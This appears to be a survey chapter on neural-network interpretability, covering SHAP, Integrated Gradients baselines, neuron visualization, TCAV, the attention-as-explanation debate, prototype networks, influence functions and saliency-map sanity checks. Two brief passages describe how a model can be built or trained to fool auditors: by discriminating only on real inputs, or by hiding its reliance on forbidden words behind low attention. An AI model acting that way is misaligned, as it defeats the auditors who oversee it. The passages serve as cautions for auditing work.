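Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's closeness weights were guesswork. They took a more principled rule from cooperative game theory, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a payoff among players who earn it together. In their version, SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known.

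Suppose a model's score is 0 with neither of two features, 0.2 with A alone, 0.1 with B alone and 0.8 with both. If A is added first, it adds 0.2 and B then adds 0.6. If B is added first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.7. There is no reason to prefer either order, so each feature's Shapley value is its average over both: (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 for A and (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 for B. The two values sum to 0.8 because the score rises from 0 to 0.8 in either order.

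For M features, the same average is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since they can come in |S|! orders and the features after i in (M − |S| − 1)!.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the complete input. Removing A lowers the model's output from 0.8 to 0.1, a loss of 0.7, and removing B lowers it to 0.2, a loss of 0.6. These losses sum to 1.3, more than the model's whole output. Together A and B produce 0.5 more than the sum of their separate effects (0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1). Occlusion counts this 0.5 in full for each feature, while the Shapley value splits it equally between them. Occlusion correctly measures what would happen if one feature disappeared, but its scores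 can't be read as shares of the output.

Lundberg and Lee argued that only Shapley values meet three requirements: the scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that another method also meets all three but gives different scores. It always adds the features in the same order and scores each one by how much the output changes. The proof therefore also needs a version of the symmetry axiom used for Integrated Gradients.

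Lundberg and Lee also asked online workers to divide the credit in two short stories. In one, three men earned $5 because their highest scorer answered five questions correctly, while the other two answered four and none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The workers' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that people find the division fair when they know the rule for the payoff, but the study didn't test whether they would understand a network whose rule they don't know.

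### Estimating Shapley values

The exact calculation needs the model's output for every set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. Ten features have 1,024 sets, 20 have about a million and 30 have more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, evaluates a sample of the sets and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does. It replaces LIME's closeness weights with

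π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where k is the number of features present and C(M, k) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting all the sets with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values. With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The sets with the most weight are those that show a feature nearly alone or nearly everything except that feature.

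The empty and complete sets have infinite weight, so the fit must match the model exactly on them. In the two-feature case, the scores for A and B must therefore sum to 0.8, which is 0.5 more than the sum of their separate effects, 0.2 and 0.1. The two one-feature sets have equal weight, so the fit adds half of this difference to each effect, giving scores of 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B.

LIME's answer depends on its closeness weights. If the complete input has a weight of 1, each one-feature copy 0.5 and the empty copy 0.1, the best fit gives the following scores:

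| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| LIME with these weights | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Sampling makes SHAP feasible for larger inputs, but it still takes a lot of computation. Lundberg and Lee ran a network on 50,000 altered copies to explain how it classified small images of handwritten digits.

### What replaces a missing feature?

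Most models can't run with an input missing, so some explanation methods simulate its removal. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counted 26 methods that do this and found that they differ in what they put in place of the missing input.

This choice can completely change the result. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 1 if a patient's blood sugar is below 3 or above 10, and 0 otherwise. A diabetic patient has a level of 12. The average level is 6, and levels outside the safe range occur in 20 per cent of all patients and 60 per cent of diabetics. The score for blood sugar is the drop in risk when another value replaces it:

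| Replacement | Average risk afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| The average level | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| A random patient's level | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A random diabetic's level | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Zero is a bad choice because a blood sugar of zero is itself a medical emergency. The other three are reasonable, but each suits a slightly different question. The last, a conditional draw, takes the new value only from cases that match the patient on the remaining features.

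In an image, a grey patch hides very little of a grey object, and its sharp edges add a new shape. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of occlusion that uses a patch of random pixels instead, though the resulting image is no more natural.

### The same problem in Integrated Gradients

Like gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with its usual black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, even if they matter to the prediction. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, in which the black parts of the animal score zero. If the baseline is another single colour, pixels of that colour score zero instead.

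The article compares several alternatives. The image that differs most from the original has no such blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original, so it can't represent an absence of information. A blurred copy seems closer to missing information, but it gives higher scores to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, and those pixels get low scores unless the user averages over many noise images. The user can also average over baselines drawn from the training photographs, which takes more computation.

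No baseline was clearly the best. One test removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how fast the class score fell, but the removed pixels had to be replaced with something. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test replaced them with blurred pixels.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of (x₁ + x₂)³ with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes 180 and 36 to them, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Integrated Gradients moves all the features from the baseline to their actual values together, so with a black baseline the network receives darker versions of the photograph. The Shapley calculation switches features one at a time, which produces stranger mixtures of original and black pixels.

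### Random or conditional draws?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by drawing the missing feature values conditional on the values that are present. These draws are hard to compute, so Kernel SHAP draws the missing values from the training data regardless of the values that are present. The two procedures agree if the features are independent, but real features rarely are.

Random draws can produce impossible cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. A random draw for the third feature almost always breaks this rule. No such case appears in the training data, yet the model's output for it affects the explanation. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates when scoring real applicants but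 not artificial ones.

Conditional draws avoid impossible cases but can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose A and B are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model outputs B. When both are 1, knowing A is enough to predict the output, so conditional draws give A and B 0.25 each. Random draws give A 0 and B 0.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available measurements, but SHAP with conditional draws gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well. The scores were also sensitive to tiny amounts of noise in the data. With noise added, no two patients had exactly the same value on any measurement, so fixing just one measurement left only the patient being explained, and all ten measurements got equal scores.

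They preferred a single explicit baseline, which always gives unused features a score of zero and lets the user choose the comparison. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could have the same age as the applicant, so that age, which she can't change, gets a score of zero. But the user has to find a suitable baseline and keep it in mind when reading the scores.

Kumar and colleagues called the choice between random and conditional draws a catch-22. They also showed that conditional scores depend on which features the user lists. Suppose the data in the earlier two-feature case has a third column, C, that exactly copies B. The model's predictions stay the same, but A's Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.53, while B's 0.35 falls to 0.27, split equally between B and C. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for the same model if one left out the duplicate column.

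Another of their objections applies to both kinds of draw. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share, whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. The equal split is defensible, since replacing either input with its average of zero would make the output zero. But it doesn't help someone decide which input to change, because raising the second by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would barely affect it.

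Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that neither kind of draw is wrong and that the choice depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model rejected her needs scores that are true to the model, and these come from random draws. Chen and colleagues trained a model on loan records, then replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with the average values of those features. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the scores came from random draws. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model, scores from random draws rank features by how much the output would change if each were replaced with its average.

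Their other experiment tested whether explanations could identify the genes that affect a drug response, rather than just the genes a model uses. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional draws spread the credit across the group, and the resulting ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. Conditional draws can also help to detect bias, by showing that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers had left out.

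This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it didn't settle the argument. Later in 2020, Covert and colleagues argued that conditional draws are the only choice consistent with the standard axioms of probability, although Lundberg and Lee co-authored both papers. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models, even exact Shapley values give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to one that is relevant. It doesn't establish how common such models are.

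## What could be learned from neurons, concepts, attention and training examples?

A heatmap shows where a network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. Several groups therefore looked for explanations other than scores for parts of the input. Some studied what single units respond to, or whether a network uses a concept such as stripes. Others examined the attention weights that text classifiers give to words, or traced predictions back to training examples.

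### What a single neuron responds to

Researchers often call a unit a neuron. One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the photographs that activate it most, but these may have many things in common, and only some of them matter. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, constructed an image instead. Their method, activation maximization, looks for

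x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x. The condition fixes the overall size of the pixel values at ρ, since otherwise the software could often raise the activation just by making the values larger. The search starts from random pixels. It computes the gradient of the activation, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it, rescales the image to size ρ and repeats until the activation stops rising. A heatmap displays the gradient, while this method uses it to change the image.

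Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting points for each neuron, in networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because such a search can easily end in many different places.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show in *Feature Visualization* that, on larger networks trained on photographs, the bare method produces fine, meaningless noise that still activates the neuron strongly. To get a recognisable picture, the user has to add a constraint that favours natural-looking images. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes noise but also real edges. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that survive such changes. The strongest constraint is a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. *Synthesizing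 the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports that the results "look almost real". But Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the generator, so the most plausible pictures may not be the most faithful to that network.

A single picture can also mislead. For one neuron, the optimised image contained eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated a deliberately varied set of images for that neuron, some had no eyes, and the images mostly shared the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network. Later experiments tested whether people can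 predict from such pictures what activates a neuron.

### Matching neurons to words

Feature visualization leaves it to the viewer to name what a picture shows. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step. They combined several image collections with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, their software marks the regions where its activation is in the top 0.5 per cent, and compares these regions with those of every labelled concept:

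IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region).

A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score exceeds 0.04, which is a low threshold. For example, if a neuron's regions cover 100 pixels and the lamps in the images cover 160, an overlap of 11 pixels is enough, because 11/249 is about 0.044. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

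They also showed people 15 image regions per neuron and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises places, people accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels for interpretable neurons, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, partly because the collection had few words for simple patterns. A neuron that responds to something missing from the collection scores badly even if its pattern is clear.

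Bau and colleagues also tested whether concepts align better with single neurons than with random mixtures of neurons. They replaced the 256 neurons of that last convolutional layer with 256 such mixtures, using a rotation that the next layer could exactly undo. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual neurons, although a network without this alignment could be just as accurate and much harder to read.

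A neuron's label describes what the neuron responds to, but not whether the network's answer depends on that neuron. For example, a network may contain a neuron that detects lamps but has almost no effect on whether the network classifies a room as a bedroom.

### Testing a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user choose a concept and measured its effect on the output. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), works as follows:

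1. Collect images of the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations at one layer. Each image becomes a point with one coordinate per neuron.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, represents the concept.
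4. For each image x of a class, such as zebras, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the zebra score as a function of them. S(x) is the rate at which the score rises when the activations move slightly in the direction of stripes.
5. Report the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has two neurons, v is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient for one photograph is (0.5, −0.2). Then S is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is positive, so this photograph counts towards the score. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs count, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score would be the same if every derivative were a hundred times smaller, so a high score shows that the effect is consistent across the class but not that it is large.

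Even a randomly chosen set of images produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction has nothing to do with the class. In one layer, this test ruled out dots as a concept for zebras despite their high score. But with so many repetitions, even an average of 0.52 can pass if the scores vary little, so passing is evidence of a stable link, but not necessarily a strong one.

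Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a known answer. They trained networks on photographs with captions printed in the image, some of them wrong, and then tested the networks with the captions removed. If a network's accuracy stayed high, it must have relied on the picture. TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps of two of the networks, made with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. The workers did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would understand those better.

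In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV showed that red mattered for fire engines, as expected, but also that the concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, even though neither network had a category for gender. In a classifier of diabetic eye disease, it showed that a sign of moderate disease was raising the score for mild disease, which was consistent with the model often grading mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw this wanted to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV only measures the weight and can't change it.

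The direction depends on the example images and can reflect anything they share. Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" concept from photographs of executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because of the executives' suits and ties. A user who tested whether a hiring model relied on "CEO" might therefore be testing for suits. Comparing a concept with similar ones, such as stripes with dots and mesh, makes the direction more specific, but the user has to think of the right comparison, and TCAV can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

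The idea that a network may represent a concept as a direction across many neurons became central to mechanistic interpretability. This field grew out of the study of neurons and tries to work out a network's calculations step by step. Because one neuron can respond to both cats and cars, researchers in the 2020s trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to split a layer's activity into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They also traced how some of these features affect each other in large language models. By late 2026 they still had no complete account of how such a model works, and in December 2026 the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic shifted its focus from that goal to safety work with nearer-term benefits.

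### The attention debate

Some text classifiers produce weights for the words as part of their normal calculation. In the networks at the centre of this debate, a recurrent layer reads the text in both directions and computes a list of numbers hₜ, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention module then gives each state a positive weight αₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the output layer receives only the weighted average

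h = Σₜ αₜhₜ.

The model computes the attention weights as part of every prediction, and they are easy to draw as a heatmap over the text, so many researchers presented them as explanations. But αₜ is a hidden state's share of an average, which may differ from a word's share of the output. Each state also carries information about the surrounding words, and its effect depends on its content as well as its weight. For example, if every state would produce a score of 2 by itself in a linear output layer, any set of weights gives a score of 2.

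Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. They first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word, using a scale on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For film reviews, attention's average agreement was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. When the task was to distinguish hockey posts from baseball posts, its agreement with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and deletion generally agreed much better with each other. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention agreed with gradients at about 0.65 on film reviews, so the mixing of information between words is a likely cause of the low agreement.

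Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original heatmap emphasised "waste" and the altered one emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. They found such alternatives for many texts in every data set. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classified as describing diabetes, where a few words were decisive and changing the weights changed the output.

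Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the altered weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights directly, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the weights offer *an* explanation, so finding another doesn't make it false.

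They proposed four tests. One gave every word the same weight. On two news tasks this reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. The networks hardly needed attention for those tasks, so the tasks couldn't settle the question. In another test, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. For notes without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a lot between these networks, which makes the altered weights for those notes less remarkable. It also suggests that a heatmap for such a patient depends partly on the random starting values.

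For a third test, they trained a new network to match the original's predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible. This succeeded. On film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different weights, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. The last test passed each set of weights to a simple network that looks at every word without its context. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this network too:

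| Source of the weights | F1, film reviews | F1, diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Network trained to have different weights | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights helped most, except on a fourth data set, about anaemia, where the different weights did just as well. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but a word can be useful for the task without being the reason for a particular prediction. Jain and Wallace had shown that an attention heatmap can't be read as a list of the words responsible for an output, at least in recurrent classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are not arbitrary. They also confirmed that a model can make the same predictions with different weights, and advised caution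 to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

Later work added reasons for caution about attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method for training a model to give little attention to forbidden words while still relying on them, which could deceive an auditor. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites a word-deletion test in which attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the words' importance better than attention alone.

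Researchers still use attention weights as partial evidence. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a case. It highlights the sentences with the most attention and checks them by removing them and running the model again. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models told not to use a certain word. The average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the models used the word and 0.012 when they avoided it, so it did not distinguish the two outcomes.

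### Comparing an image with stored examples

Prototype networks build the explanation into the classifier. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the network classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of particular sparrows in the training data.

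Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The network measures the squared distance between the prototype and every cell, and converts the smallest distance into a similarity score. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities. During training, one penalty pulls at least one part of each image towards a prototype, and another keeps images away from the prototypes of other classes, as *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) explains. The software also matches each prototype to the nearest patch of a real training image, so it can show the user a picture.

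ProtoPNet classified 200 species of birds about as accurately as comparable networks without prototypes. The similarities it displays are the numbers it adds up to determine the class, so this part of the explanation is faithful by design. But the network computes those similarities from its internal numbers, while a person sees only two image patches. The patches may look alike in colour, shape or texture, and the picture doesn't show which of these raised the similarity score. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020) therefore adds a second method to explain the prototypes.

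The location is also approximate. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a version with a 7 by 7 grid for an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, which is even coarser than the Grad-CAM maps.

### Tracing a prediction to its training data

ProtoPNet shows training images that resemble the input, but these aren't necessarily the ones that shaped the prediction. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) looked for the training examples whose removal would change a prediction most. Measuring this directly requires deleting each example in turn, retraining the model and comparing the predictions, which takes 50,000 training runs for 50,000 examples. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the change without retraining.

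Training minimises the loss L, a measure of the model's error. If the training set has n examples, removing the example z changes the loss on a test case t by approximately

(1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Both gradients are with respect to the model's weights, not the pixels. ∇L(z) describes how z pulls on each weight, and ∇L(t) describes how a change in each weight would affect the loss on the test case. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse converts the pull of z into a movement of the weights. Removing z hardly moves the weights where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples hold them in place, but moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat.

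Suppose a model has 1,000 training examples and two weights that don't interact, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1. If the loss gradient is ∇L(z) = (2, 2) for a training example z and ∇L(t) = (1, 1) for a test case t, removing z raises the loss on t by about (2/10 + 2/0.1)/1,000 = 0.0202. Almost all of this increase comes from the second weight, which has the lower curvature, even though z's gradient is the same for both weights. The increase means z was helping the model with t, whereas a decrease would mean z was making the prediction worse.

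A network with 60 million weights has a Hessian with 3.6 million billion entries, so the software never builds the full matrix. It approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient through a series of faster calculations.

On a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the effects of actual retraining. On a convolutional network the correlation was 0.86, but this network had only 2,616 weights. Koh and Liang's best example of debugging also used a linear model. They removed all but four of the children from a set of hospital records, and three of those four had been readmitted. The model then made many mistakes about children. For one of these mistakes, influence functions showed that each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The model's weights would not have revealed the problem, because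 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child.

The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is usually not true of deep networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared estimated rankings of training examples with rankings from retraining. In a tiny network for classifying irises, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. They could compute the Hessian exactly for these networks, so the errors didn't come from approximating its inverse. They suspected that the loss curves too sharply in deep networks for the formula to hold.

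On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, even the results of retraining were noisy, so there may be no stable answer for the formula to estimate. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the procedures for checking the estimates.

Researchers nevertheless still use influence functions, with approximations that scale to large language models, to debug models, select training data and work out how to credit its owners. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right examples. They trained one model on data that included sentences with a certain property, such as reflexive pronouns like "himself", and another with all of those sentences removed. For test cases that only the first model got right,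 they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the property itself, and the results varied with the property, model size and approximation. A sentence may rank highly because it shares some other feature with the test case. In earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, a keyword search was better than influence scores at finding texts that state a fact. Checking influence scores by retraining still takes a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used the scores to study how language models generalise grammar, this check took about 5,700 hours of processor time, or almost eight months on a single chip.

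## Did the explanations reflect what the network computed?

It is hard to check whether a heatmap is faithful because, for most networks, nobody has the correct scores to compare it with. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) point out in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that obtaining those scores would require a full understanding of how the network reaches its decisions, and people use heatmaps because they lack that understanding.

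There may be no single correct heatmap for a decision. A heatmap uses thousands of pixel scores to explain one class score. If the pixel scores only have to add up to the class score, infinitely many sets of scores qualify, as Wang and colleagues note. Axioms such as symmetry narrow the choice but don't guarantee a useful explanation.

Researchers tested explanations indirectly by deleting pixels, scrambling the network's weights, altering the input slightly or comparing one method with another. These tests are better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones, and a good result doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone.

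### Deleting the important pixels

In the most common test, researchers paint over the highest-scoring pixels in grey and measure how far the class score or the accuracy falls. If the heatmap marks the pixels the network relies on, the drop should be steep. But the network wasn't trained on images altered this way, so the drop may come from the grey specks themselves rather than from the loss of the pixels underneath.

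Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that labels 76.68 per cent of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image with its average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of each image still held most of the information needed, so the first network had failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

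Their own test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), takes this into account:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Hooker and colleagues did this for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and average the results.

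A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the heatmap. Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on invented data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't drop until the 12 useless features were gone.

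On ImageNet, with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 |

All three basic methods did worse than a random choice of pixels and worse than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. On photographs of birds, removing the 90 per cent of pixels that it ranked highest lowered accuracy only from 66.65 to 65.02 per cent, while removing those that the plain gradient ranked highest lowered it to 56.08 per cent. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which computes the variance of the maps,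 did far better than everything else.

The basic methods did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues kept the sign of the scores when ranking pixels, so a pixel with a large negative score counted as unimportant. When they squared the scores first, ranking pixels only by the magnitude of their scores, the basic methods did slightly better than chance. Simonyan and colleagues' original gradient map also ignored the sign, so the result with squared scores is probably a fairer measure of it.

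ROAR also tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their faces and the heatmap correctly marks the face. A network retrained without the face can learn to use the tail instead, so its accuracy stays high even though the heatmap was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem of redundant features and argued that testing several levels of removal would reveal it, because accuracy would drop suddenly once the last redundant feature was removed.

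ROAR results also depend on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph without using a network to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when they removed scattered pixels and 28 per cent when they removed one random rectangle. They also blurred the heatmaps from a range of methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the network. It still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, sometimes only slightly. ROAD, a later variant intended to remove some of ROAR's biases, had the same weakness.

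*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already suggested that smooth maps have an advantage in ROAR, since smoothing the maps of its own method brought its results level with Grad-CAM's. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well, as Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed more scattered pixels.

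### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested a weaker requirement in two ways. If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning.

For the first test, they took a trained Inception network and replaced the weights of its output layer with random numbers. They then randomized the next block of layers, and so on through 17 steps until no learned weights remained. At each step they computed new heatmaps for the same photographs and compared them with the originals, by eye and with several similarity measures. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others intact.

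For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in collections of small images of digits and clothes, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. A large network can memorise such labels, and theirs gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A heatmap from such a network should look different from one from a network trained on the correct labels.

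The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. This fits the earlier theoretical finding that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

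Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores changed almost at once. Once the top layers were random, the correlation between the old and new signed rankings was about zero. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, and a small invented example shows what this does:

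| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Trained score | Random gradient | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.08 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both scores have changed sign, so evidence for the class has become evidence against it. But a heatmap that shows only the size of the scores looks much the same, with one black pixel, one dim and one bright, because the pattern comes from the photograph.

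*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this by leaving out the multiplication by the input. The Integrated Gradients maps for an image then looked random from the third step of the randomization onwards. On text, the method passed the check even with the multiplication. The software adds up the scores over the list of numbers that represents each word, so the effects of multiplying by the input largely cancel out. A method's test results on images may therefore not hold for text.

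Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, but its output closely resembled some of the heatmaps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Someone who expects a network to recognise a bird by its outline could easily take such a picture as evidence that it does.

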